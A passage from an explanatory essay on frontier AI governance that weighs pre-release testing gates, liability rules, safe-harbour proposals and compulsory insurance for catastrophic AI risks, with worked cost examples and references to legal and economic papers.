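Exempting small companies from review is also risky. A company with few assets has the least to lose if it is held liable for a disaster, so it has the weakest reason to be careful. If a start-up could build a dangerous model cheaply, a revenue threshold would exempt the developer that most needs review. A threshold based on what the model can do would avoid this, but officials would need to test more models.

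Foreign and open-weight models are the hardest problem for a national gate. Axios reported in June that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems as good as the best American models at cybersecurity, although government tests of Kimi K3 in July found it well behind. If a model outside the gate had a 50 per cent chance of causing the same disaster, the gate's expected benefit would halve, and the break-even chance in the example would double to 1.2 per cent. Delay could still help if defenders used the time. Kahn also points out that China has AI rules, some of them stricter than America's, so the United States would not be alone in slowing its companies down.

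Passing a test can also give people too much confidence. In the example, if one release in 100 is dangerous and the test catches half of the dangerous ones, about one in 200 of the models that pass is still dangerous. If developers and customers then became careless enough to double the remaining risk, the gate would have cost $1.5 billion without reducing the risk. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, told Axios that laboratories could also "game" the benchmarks. Testers can reduce both problems by changing their tasks and publishing how much a test could have missed, but they should never call a model safe just because it passed.

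### Combining tests, liability and insurance

In Shavell's model, using testing and liability together is usually better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes companies with more dangerous activities to do more than the minimum. If companies could pay for only a small part of the harm, liability would add nothing and the regulator would need the higher standard. That supports strict tests for catastrophic risks and lighter rules for everything else.

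Legal scholars disagree about whether tort law or regulation should lead. Weil would put tort law at the centre, while *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Those gaps are large in the United States, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier models.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety work thoroughly, partly so that regulators can check their claims. The same records could help a court decide whether a developer had been careless. A law could also require certain tests, so that a developer could not protect itself by choosing not to look for problems.

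Another question is whether passing a test should protect a company from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt into certification by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives an economic reason for such a bargain. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of a wrong verdict can discourage companies from doing useful things. The paper argues that meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

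For frontier AI, reducing a developer's liability makes more sense than removing it entirely. The test in the example misses half of dangerous releases. Full protection would cover those releases too, leaving the developer with no financial reason to look for what the testers had missed. The Institute for Security and Technology also wants liability for severe harms to remain, with no blanket exemption.

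Insurance could make developers more careful if insurers demanded precautions before selling a policy. But existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, so they would not cover some of the worst disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some insurers are starting to exclude AI harms altogether. It predicts that insurance will work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

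Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a single specialist insurer that the developers own together. An insurer that one developer owned and that covered only that developer would not meet the requirement. He expects insurers to correct some of the overconfidence of young companies and to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. He has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund his research.

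*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the example of nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of every American reactor must carry insurance. If an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the other plants. A similar scheme for frontier AI would spread the cost across about five developers, far fewer companies than own the more than 90 American reactors.

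A $20 billion policy would be too small to change the company's decision in the example. The insurer's expected loss would be 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, so it would have no more reason than the company to insist on a $1 billion precaution.

Trout has also suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. In this example, it would charge the company $4.5 billion to cover the $450 billion that the company could not pay. If the government waived the premium for companies that took the precaution, the company would spend $1 billion to save $4.5 billion. It can afford the premium even though it could never pay for the disaster. The government would still have to estimate the chance of disaster before release, which would require much of the same information as a gate.
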